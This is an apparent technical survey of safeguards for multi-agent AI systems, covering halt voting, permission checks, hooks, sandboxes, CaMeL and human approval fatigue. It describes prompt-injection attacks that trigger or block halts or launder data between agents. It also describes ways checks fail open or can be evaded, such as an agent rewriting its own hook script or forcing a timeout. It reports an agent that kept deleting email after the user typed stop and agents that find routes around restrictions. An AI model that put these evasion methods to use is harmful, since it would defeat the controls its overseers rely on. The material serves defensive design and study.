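| Faulty runs stopped, one vote | 99.9% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Faulty runs stopped, two votes | 98.9% | 74.5% | 50% |

Shared mistakes reduce false alarms under the one-vote rule, because the errors fall in the same runs, but they also reduce detection. A designer who expected to catch 98.9% of faults catches 74.5% in the middle case, and adding more agents of the same kind would hardly raise that.

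Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ. In the AI Village, agents from several companies still trusted the same empty file. Giving the voters different evidence may help more. One agent could read the team's messages while another sees only the database's record of changes. Ordinary code could also cast one of the votes, such as a check that votes to halt the program if more than 100 records disappear in a minute.

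### One injected message can stop everything

Under a one-vote rule, an attacker can disrupt the team by deceiving only one agent. A web page might contain a false report of a security breach and an instruction for every AI system reading it to halt immediately. If the researcher believes the page, the program ends, even though the researcher's only tool is web search. If the program ends on a keyword, the researcher can end it by quoting the keyword in its report, even if it doesn't believe the page.

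Requiring two votes to end the program helps if only one agent sees the attacker's text. Suppose each agent that reads it has a 5% chance of obeying. If only the researcher reads it, the attack works 5% of the time when one vote is enough and never when two are required. If a group chat broadcasts the text to all ten agents and they react independently, the attack works 40% of the time with one vote and 8.6% with two. If they all react alike, it works 5% of the time under either rule.

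The harness could use the marks for web text described earlier to decide how to respond to an alarm. If an agent that had read outside material raised an alarm, the harness would pause the program, and only a person or an agent without the mark could then end it.

An attacker may also want to prevent a halt. If one vote is enough to halt a team of ten agents, the attacker has to use injected text to keep all ten from voting to halt, but if two votes are needed, keeping nine from voting is enough. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to halt the team maliciously but slightly easier to prevent a halt.

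### The typed commands that did not stop OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue had the authority to end the program, was present, and was trying to end it. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation, so readers can compare what she typed with what the software recognised.

According to Yue, her instruction to ask first had worked on a small test inbox, but the agent lost it because her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to trash old emails until she reached the computer running it.

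It isn't clear how much she lost. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a speaker saying that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

OpenClaw did have a forced stop that worked through chat. A code change from around the same time, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows how the stop worked before that change. The harness aborted the run if the whole message was `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched. Her installed version isn't known, but if it used this list, the single word "stop" should have aborted the run, while "STOP OPENCLAW" would have gone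 to the model as an ordinary message.

The release that followed, OpenClaw (2026), added many phrases, including all three of Yue's. The table compares the old list with the one in OpenClaw's current guide, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

| Whole message | Aborted the run before the change | Listed as a stop phrase now |
|---|---|---|
| stop | yes | yes |
| wait | yes | no |
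| do not do that | no | yes |
| stop don't do anything | no | yes |
| stop openclaw | no | yes |
| stop deleting my email | no | no |

A message that matches no stop command goes to the model, and by default OpenClaw now delivers it at the model's next step, after the current tool calls have finished. Its other queueing modes hold ordinary messages until the run ends, except for one that aborts the run when a new message arrives. Older documentation copied by openskynet, an offshoot of OpenClaw, lists one of the waiting modes as the default. If Yue's version had that default, the model may not have received "STOP OPENCLAW" while it was still deleting, so the screenshot doesn't establish that the model disregarded her.

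Either way, Yue used the same chat box to send commands to the harness and to talk to the model, and she had no easy way to tell which she was doing. A longer list of phrases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the harness stopped at any message containing "stop", it would also abort when a user asked it to stop a newsletter subscription, much as AutoGen's keyword can end a run when an agent only mentions it. OpenClaw avoids that by matching only whole messages, so it doesn't treat "stop deleting my email" as a command to halt.

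A stop control outside the conversation doesn't depend on how a message is interpreted. OpenClaw's web interface has a Stop button that calls the harness directly. But according to OpenClaw's guide, users should stop background commands by asking the agent to kill them, which again depends on the agent's cooperation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require a control of this kind for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, which covers human oversight, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

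The article doesn't prescribe a technology or a time limit, and it doesn't forbid agents from stopping the program too. But a message that the model can ignore would be a weak way to meet the requirement. In a team of agents, ending every agent may not leave the system in a "safe state" if a batch of unsent emails is still in a queue.

The provider must build the control. The provider is whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name, including companies outside the EU that sell there. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "High-risk" covers certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The four-agent team, which repairs a company's software,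 would not normally be high-risk, though a similar team that ranked job applicants normally would be.

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

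## How permissions are checked while the system runs

Suppose an injected sentence in the researcher's report leads the coder in the four-agent team to request the shell command `./release.sh`, which runs a script that uploads the new version to the company's hosting provider. The coder can request this because it has a shell, even though it has no deploy tool. Six checks could prevent the upload, one before the coder makes its request and five afterwards.

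Before the model writes anything, the harness decides which tools to describe to it. A coder without a shell would probably never have made the request. When the request arrives, the harness checks that the coder has a tool with that name and that the arguments have the right format. A rule or hook then compares the command with a policy. If the policy doesn't determine whether to allow the command, the harness may refer it to a person or a classifier (here, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe). While the command runs, a sandbox (limits that the operating system places on a program) can block its access to certain files and network addresses. Finally, the hosting provider checks the key that the script presents.

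| Check | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Tools offered | The agent's role | The particular request |
| Name and arguments | Whether the agent has the tool and the call has the right format | What the script does |
| Rule or hook | The command, the agent and the working folder | What the script does, unless the check opens the file |
| Person or classifier | The command and some of the conversation behind it | Whether the reasons given for it are true |
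| Sandbox | Each file and address the script tries to reach | Why the script needs them |
| Outside service | The key and the incoming request | Which agent sent it, if several share a key |

The sandbox and the outside service respond to what the script actually tries to do, so they work even if nobody understood the command. But they have little information about the command's purpose. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

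Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a combination of checks on a benchmark of 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% with every check in place. The sandbox accounted for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. In Jing's design, agents submit structured requests, so the policy check never has to interpret shell commands. An approval works once, and only for the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can get a harmless command approved and then swap in another. The benchmark also exposed four implementation faults that the design review had missed.

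### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every action against a policy and that the checked program can neither skip nor alter. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

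The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It assumed that an attacker might already be a legitimate user who could write programs. An agent that has read a web page containing injected instructions is in much the same position as that attacker.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with this check suspended, even while working for a user. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times.

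A harness has an advantage over that system because the model can't alter it directly, though it might do so through its tools. In Claude Code, the script behind a hook often sits in the project's own folder, and Claude Code normally picks up edits to hook settings while it runs. An agent with a shell could therefore rewrite the script that checks its actions, unless another rule protects the folder. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, an organisation can define hooks in centrally managed settings, which users and projects can't switch off. The script also has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write.

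Claude Code can run a hook before nearly every tool call, including calls by subagents. But running a script such as `./release.sh` is a single call, however many actions the script takes, so the hook doesn't run before each action. A sandbox comes closer to checking every action.

Being small enough to verify is the hardest requirement for a harness to meet. Claude Code's hooks alone come in five types and can respond to 33 kinds of event. Even L3M has proofs only for individual checks.

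Anderson thought existing machines could support a secure query system, provided users could only query a database and not write programs. The same reasoning supports giving an agent a few fixed tools instead of a shell.

### A hook for read-only database queries

Anthropic gives an example of a subagent called "db-reader" that should only read from a database. Its only tool is the shell, and a hook has to make it read-only:

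1. The subagent requests a shell command.
2. Before running it, Claude Code sends the request to a short script.
3. The script extracts the command and searches it for seven words: INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, CREATE, ALTER and TRUNCATE, in capitals or not.
4. If it finds one, it exits with code 2. Claude Code blocks the command and tells the subagent that only SELECT queries are allowed. (SELECT is the database command for reading.)
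5. Otherwise the script exits with code 0, which means that it has no objection, and Claude Code's other permission checks apply.

The error message misstates the rule. The script forbids seven words and allows everything else. The table shows what it would do with five commands, four of which use `psql`, a program that sends queries to a database.

| Command | Effect | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| `psql -c "DELETE FROM customers"` | Deletes every customer | Blocks it |
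| `psql -c "SELECT delete_customer(7)"` | Runs a stored function that deletes a customer | No objection |
| `psql -f cleanup.sql` | Runs whatever the file contains | No objection |
| `rm orders.db` | Deletes a database file | No objection |
| `psql -c "SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE status = 'update'"` | Only reads | Blocks it |

The second command passes because the script looks for whole words, and the underscore makes `delete_customer` a different word.

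A database account with read-only rights is a better limit because the database checks what a query would change. It would reject the deletion in the first command however the agent wrote it. It might still allow the second command if the stored function runs with its owner's rights, which would be another confused deputy. The account doesn't restrict `rm`, so the designer should also replace the shell with a tool that only sends queries.

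### How checks fail quietly

A user who copies the db-reader example can also end up with no check at all.

| Mistake | What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent's file has `hook:` instead of `hooks:` | Claude Code ignores the field and runs the subagent without the hook | Debug log |
| The script isn't executable | The hook fails and the command goes ahead | Error notice in the transcript |
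| The script uses exit code 1 to refuse | Claude Code treats this as a fault in the hook, and the command goes ahead | Error notice in the transcript |
| The user hasn't trusted the project's folder | Claude Code skips the hook but still runs the subagent | Debug log |
| The computer lacks `jq`, the program that extracts the command | The script searches an empty text, finds nothing and exits with 0 | Debug log |

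In each case Claude Code's other permission checks still apply, but the hook adds no check of its own. It is easy to use exit code 1 by mistake because it is the usual sign of failure on Unix systems. The trust rule affects unattended teams most, since neither starting Claude Code non-interactively nor having trusted a parent folder counts as trusting the folder. For security, Claude Code also ignores hooks in subagent files that come with plugins, so a role that someone repackages as a plugin loses its check.

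Trying a forbidden action is the only reliable way to find these mistakes. Anthropic suggests asking db-reader to run an UPDATE and confirming that Claude Code blocks it. The test is worth repeating whenever someone moves the files or changes the settings.

#### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action is blocked. Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. If a script run by a hook before a tool call doesn't finish within ten minutes, the call continues to the other permission checks.

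Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes such a hook fail closed if its script is missing, crashes, times out or exits with code 1. It has no effect if Claude Code never loads the hook, or if the script exits with 0 because `jq` is missing. The default varies between computers. On Windows without Git Bash (a program that runs Unix-style commands), a broken hook can block the call by default.

Failing open is riskier than it would be if checks only broke down by accident, because an attacker may be able to cause the breakdown. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent write a command so long that the checking script times out.

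But failing closed isn't always safer. A Claude Code hook can stop an agent from finishing, for instance until its tests pass. If that hook failed closed, a missing script would keep the agent working forever, so `onFailure` has no effect for such hooks. The same applies to halting authority. If a permission check breaks, the harness should refuse a deployment but usually let an emergency stop through.

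### What a monitor can't enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind, even one that never breaks. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. They can see what has happened so far, but not what will happen next or what would have happened in another run. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. In symbols, a set Γ of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ,

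σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. This means that every unacceptable run reaches a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable, and the monitor can step in at that point.

"Never deploy without review" is a safety property because once the publisher deploys an unreviewed version, no later event can undo the violation. The monitor only has to record whether a review has taken place and block the deployment if it hasn't. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor similarly forbids sending messages once the program has read a file.

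The monitor can never establish that the coder has broken the rule "always report back", because however long the coder has worked without reporting, it might still report at the next step. Stopping the coder wouldn't help, since a stopped coder can't report.

A designer can replace the promise with something enforceable:

- A deadline. "Report within ten minutes" is a safety property, as Schneider notes of limits on waiting time. The harness can satisfy it by stopping the coder after nine minutes, but then nobody gets a report.
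- A condition on finishing. Claude Code lets a hook refuse to let a subagent finish, so the hook can insist on a report first. A coder that loops until it reaches its turn limit would still never report.
- A substitute. A harness that can add actions, as well as stop them, can tell the coordinator "no report from the coder" when time runs out. The coordinator then at least hears something.

Schneider's result also explains why rules about untrusted information block harmless work. Whether a web page influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written without the page, which a monitor can't observe in a single run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as "no email after reading the web", which also stops emails that the page didn't affect.

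Combining monitors is simpler. If every monitor must allow an action, together they enforce all of their rules, and adding another monitor can never permit an action that the others forbid.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A Claude Code hook can also ask a language model for a decision, or start a subagent that reads files before deciding. The model could recognise that a query about tickets marked "update" is harmless, and the subagent could open `release.sh` and see that it deploys software. In auto mode, a classifier reviews a subagent's tool calls, then reviews its final report before the parent agent receives it.

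But a judge may give different answers to the same request, and an attacker can write text meant to influence its answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge misses 1% of attacks and an attacker can make 100 attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, which helps if the rule covers the attack. If the rule has a gap, every attempt that uses the gap succeeds.

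A judge works best alongside fixed prohibitions if it can only refuse actions or refer them to a person, and can never override a prohibition. In Claude Code, a hook's exit code of 2 likewise blocks a call even if the hook's other output allows it. However, the `onFailure` setting isn't available for model-based hooks, so a prohibition that must fail closed belongs in a script or in the permission settings.

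A model can also help write rules instead of judging each action. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose requirements from a fixed list of forms, such as "A must come before B", and ordinary software turned them into logical formulas, all of which were valid. When models wrote the formulas directly, Haiku produced an entirely valid set for 96 of 97 tasks, but GPT-4.1 nano did so for only 12. Valid formulas can still express the wrong rule, and Haiku identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks.

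### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack. It develops Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. A task proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside material. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
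2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the planning model, and labels it with its sources and with who may read it.
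5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan is to read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in the messages, and send Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". A malicious message in the channel can't add a step, because the plan is already written, but it might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop the text from being sent to that address, but it would also block the message to the real Bob, whose address comes from the same channel.

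Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks when there were no attacks. Many of the others failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably have fewer of these failures.

#### When CaMeL agents work together

CaMeL's protection of a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also send the data to an outside email address.

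The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans exactly. But the orchestrator's plan put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the injected text before writing its plan, and added the email to that plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next.

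Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap between agents by separating each message into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the data keep their labels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it, as the job-applicant attack did.

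In these tests CaMeL ran without policies on data, so the results show whether an attacker could change the agents' plans, but not whether one could change a value such as Julie's name.

#### Checking a plan before it runs

Because CaMeL writes its plan in advance, software can also check it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT does this with a model checker, a program that examines every path through a simplified version of the plan. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planning model and prompts it for a corrected plan.

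This avoids Schneider's limit, which applies only to mechanisms that monitor a run. CaMeLoT can require that every path through the plan eventually includes a report. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that opened an incident ticket and never resolved it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules tested because CaMeL can't express them, so the results reflect the kinds of rules each system can check, not how often real plans are unsafe.

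CaMeLoT guarantees only that the plan contains the report. The messaging tool may still fail, or the computer may crash before the report is sent. Some rules also depend on facts not known until the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo tool-call policies in advance, and it leaves the rest to CaMeL. It also needs a complete plan, which a coder that decides what to do next after each test result doesn't have.

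*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes Python as a poor language for such plans because features like dynamic typing make programs hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT therefore accepts only a small part of Python and asks the model to rewrite plans that use anything else.

### What a log must record

Investigators can use a log to find out which agent requested an action and why the checks allowed it, although logging can't prevent the action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording model versions, prompts, tool descriptions, proposed actions, decisions to allow or refuse, network destinations and results. The log should be kept in append-only storage that the model can't access.

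A log of only completed actions would omit the requests that the harness refused, which may be the earliest sign of an injection. Recording which checks ran on each call would also help. If the hook for db-reader stopped loading, the log would show that agent's commands without a hook result, and someone could notice before any data was lost.

In a team of agents, each log entry also has to identify the agent. Claude Code gives hooks the subagent's identifier and type, along with the session, the user prompt and the tool call, so a hook can record all of these. Anthropic's short example of a logging hook only adds the line "Memory operation initiated" to a file in the user's home folder, without naming the agent or the operation. An agent with an unrestricted shell under the same user account could delete that line.

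## What restrictions cost

Preventing the researcher in the four-agent team from messaging the publisher closes a direct route from a malicious web page to the deploy tool, but it also means the researcher can't quickly tell the publisher about a mistake in the announcement to customers. Most restrictions block some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones. People also have to spend time approving actions and maintaining the rules, and restrictions can leave a team unable to handle a situation nobody planned for.

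### Task success

Defences against malicious instructions can make agents less cooperative, a loss that researchers in 2025 called the "multi-agent security tax". They measured how often a team under attack avoided producing the attacker's outcome, and how often its agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions. Two of the four defences they tested added safety instructions to the agents' prompts, and the other two, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. One version of each type concentrated on refusing malicious instructions, while the other also had agents act against their spread. For some models, the safest agents were also the least cooperative.

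This tax comes from making agents suspicious of what they read. Removing a channel doesn't make an agent more suspicious of messages from the remaining ones, so a designer can limit who talks to whom without incurring this form of the tax. However, the system loses the useful messages that the channel would have carried.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, provide some evidence about how much restrictions reduce performance. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools, prompts and total computation the same and varied only the model and the arrangement of agents. The table shows average success overall and on two of the benchmarks.

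| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | All six | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | Nobody; software joins the answers together | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Centralised | A coordinator and each worker | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator and each worker, plus some workers with each other | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

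In a team of four, sending everything through a coordinator cuts the direct channels from twelve to six. Centralised teams scored 1.4 percentage points lower on average than teams in which everyone could talk, a difference that may be noise, and they did slightly better on financial analysis. Forbidding workers to message one another therefore seems to do little harm to performance if they can still reach a coordinator. Cutting all contact seems to do much more harm, though some of that loss probably arose because the independent agents' answers were combined without being checked.

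The case for a coordinator can be overstated, too. Kim and colleagues estimate error growth, meaning the extra work that coordination failures cause, at 4.4-fold in centralised teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones and 17.2-fold among independent agents. This measure doesn't count wrong answers. Independent agents failed only 1.18 times as many tasks as single agents (63.0% against 53.4%). After controlling for other measures such as efficiency, error growth didn't significantly predict success. The tests also had no attacker, so they don't measure how far injected text would spread.

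Dividing the work among agents may hurt performance more than limiting their channels. On the planning tasks, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent, because each step depended on the one before and the agents used their token budget on messages. That budget averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so a larger one might narrow the gap. Teams also tended not to help where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, which newer models do more often. A company that wants separate permissions for a step-by-step job might therefore do better to keep one agent and change its tools at each step, as in Del Rosario and colleagues' two-layer proposal.

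How precisely a restriction targets the danger matters as well. In the tests described earlier, IsolateGPT lost far more ordinary tasks than SEAGENT did.

### Human attention

A person who approves each action can stop a dangerous one only if they notice it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the plan being a poor idea.

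Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed six that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

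The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is why asking more often can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling results. Suppose a session contains five dangerous commands. One harness asks the user about 20 actions, including four of the five. Another asks about 200, including all five, spread evenly. At the testers' rates, the first user stops 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 dangerous commands on average, and the second stops

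1.25 × 0.17 + 3.75 × 0.05 = 0.40

because only a quarter of the second user's prompts come before the attention has worn off. The numbers of prompts and commands are invented.

Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also looking less closely.

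Permission prompts often give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of those, and the prompt didn't make the effect clear in 31. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

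#### Fewer prompts

Sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project, and denies network access by default.

Automatic review reduces approval prompts further. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a separate agent reviews actions that would leave the sandbox. In this mode, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.

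The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode makes mistakes in both directions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. A wrong block usually leads to one retry, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code turns to the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended. At a rate of 0.4%, a run would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, so Claude Code could end a long unattended job in which every action was harmless.

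#### What L3M measured

A designer can also save approvers' attention by giving agents only tools that need no approval. L3M calls a tool "tame" if the harness can undo its effects or if a token limited in advance what it could reach. Some tame tools can therefore take irreversible actions, such as uploading code to an approved repository.

Eisenach and colleagues measured the downsides of restrictions on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times. In two of the setups, a second model reviewed every shell command. No person was present, so the harness settled any remaining disagreement with a fixed answer.

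| Setup | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53 |
| L3M with a shell, review, disputed commands allowed | 40.5% | 101 |
| L3M with a shell, review, disputed commands refused | 43.2% | 107 |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 53 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can, based on tasks solved at least once. Counting individual attempts, the tame setup succeeded 18 times and the shell 34 times, which is closer to half. Permissions are not the only cause of the gap between L3M and Claude Code, because nobody had tuned L3M for performance and only Claude Code's shell could reach the network.

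Review had no significant effect on success, but it nearly doubled the number of model calls. It covered about a quarter of all tool calls, and 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would normally settle, or about six per 1,000 tool calls overall. The experiment contained no attacks, so it measures the overhead of review but not how much protection it gives.

### Administration

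Suppose the company gives its four-agent team a sixth tool, for querying the customer database. Someone now has to decide which of the six tools each of the four roles may use, which is 4 × 6 = 24 decisions. Each role may or may not message each of the other three, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 directed channels. There are also 16 decisions about which roles each role may create, 12 about which it may halt, and four about whether it may end the program. With r roles and t tools, the total is

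rt + r(r − 1) + r² + r(r − 1) + r = rt + 3r² − r

A system with four roles and six tools has 68 permissions to set across tools, messages, creating agents and halting. With eight roles and twelve tools there are 280, so doubling both roughly quadruples the number. Rules about arguments, credentials and data add more, as do limits on how many agents a role may create.

Refusing by default makes the list much shorter because nobody has to write out the refusals. The team's original table needed only 17 entries: five for tools, eight for channels, one for creating agents and three for halting. It also had a standing rule that the coordinator may halt any agent it creates.

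People who find this tiresome tend to write very broad rules. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands. It found that 5% had rules allowing any command, and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Auto mode ignores such rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Sandboxes need upkeep too, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

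#### Letting a model write the rules

A language model can do much of the policy writing, but its first attempt is often wrong. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working directly from written requirements produced a fully correct policy for fewer than one in six of 372 inputs. Most often it failed by producing no usable policy, which is easier to notice than a missing prohibition. The paper also tested a pipeline that broke the job into steps. Both methods produced policies for eight inputs that called for explicit prohibitions. The direct method included all the required prohibitions in three of those cases, and the pipeline did so in seven.

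Checking policies can be partly automated. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a person approves a plan of what the policy should do, a model proposes policies, and a verifier accepts only those that match the plan. The results agreed with an independently prepared policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. In the completed runs, every remaining mistake came from the plan. The person therefore still has to check the plan, but no longer has to read the code.

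Concrete examples may be easier to check than a plan. *Reparo* (2026) tests a policy with sample requests and the expected answer to each. For the four-agent team, one test could check that the policy refuses a request by the researcher to email a customer. Reparo uses a model to help write the policy, and 99.0% to 100% of its policies were valid after repair. A valid policy can still give the wrong answer, and the expected answer in a test can also be wrong. When people reviewed a sample of the test cases, they confirmed 91.5% to 96.9% as correct.

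These results concern access policies in general, not roles for agents. With agent roles, whoever writes a rule might also benefit from making it loose, so a coordinator shouldn't approve the policy that limits its own permissions. A person could review only the changes that widen permissions, as in Progent.

### Adaptability

Suppose the coder traces the flaw to damaged records in the customer database, but its role doesn't include the database tool. If roles are fixed in advance, the team has to wait for a person to change the permissions table. If the coordinator can create roles at run time, it can add a "database repairer" and carry on.

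Fixed roles are much easier to check than invented ones. Before the program starts, a person can read the one table in use and try some of the actions it forbids. The 24 tool decisions can produce 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different tables. With invented roles, any of these might appear during a run, so the harness needs a rule that covers all of them, such as attenuation.

The limit then has to be wide enough for every role the coordinator might need. A coordinator that may create both database repairers and publishers must be able to grant both the database tool and the email tool. If it were deceived, it could give both to one agent, which could then email customer records to a stranger. Attenuation wouldn't prevent this. A rule that no role may combine the two tools would prevent it, provided the harness also controlled what the agents could send each other.

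With the approved templates described earlier, the coordinator could still write new instructions freely. The company could also approve several complete arrangements and pick one for each task. Results from Kim and colleagues give some support to the second approach. Their statistical model used measurable properties, such as the number of tools and a single agent's success rate, to pick the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases it hadn't seen. They also cite a system that adapts its arrangement to each query and performs comparably at 6% to 45% of the cost. Both results measure performance, not whether a generated set of permissions is safe.

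Agents can also adapt without new permissions. L3M's agents can write their own tools within a fixed set of permissions, although in the Terminal-Bench tests this helped the tame setup solve only one more task out of 37. Codex's reviewer explains why it refuses an action, and OpenAI reports that Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. The same persistence can be dangerous when restrictions have gaps. Anthropic observes that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, and the PocketOS agent found its token while looking for a way past an obstacle.

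### Design choices compared

| Design choice | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Workers may message only the coordinator | Keeps injected text from passing directly between workers | Direct questions between workers; everything depends on the coordinator |
| Agents trained or told to be suspicious | Makes malicious messages less likely to succeed | Some harmless requests |
| Tame tools only | Limits damage without asking anyone | About a third of the tasks L3M solved with a shell |
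| A person approves every action | Lets someone stop an action that every other check allows | Attention, which fades as prompts accumulate |
| A sandbox | Limits commands that nobody understood | Setup time, and work that needs the network |
| Automatic review | Catches many dangerous actions and saves prompts | Extra model calls; some mistakes in both directions |
| Separate permissions for each role | Limits what one deceived agent can do itself | Time to write and maintain the rules |
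| Model-written rules with a verifier | Catches policies that don't match the approved plan | Time to check the plan, whose mistakes carry over |
| Two votes to halt the program | Prevents most needless stops | A few faults that only one agent notices |
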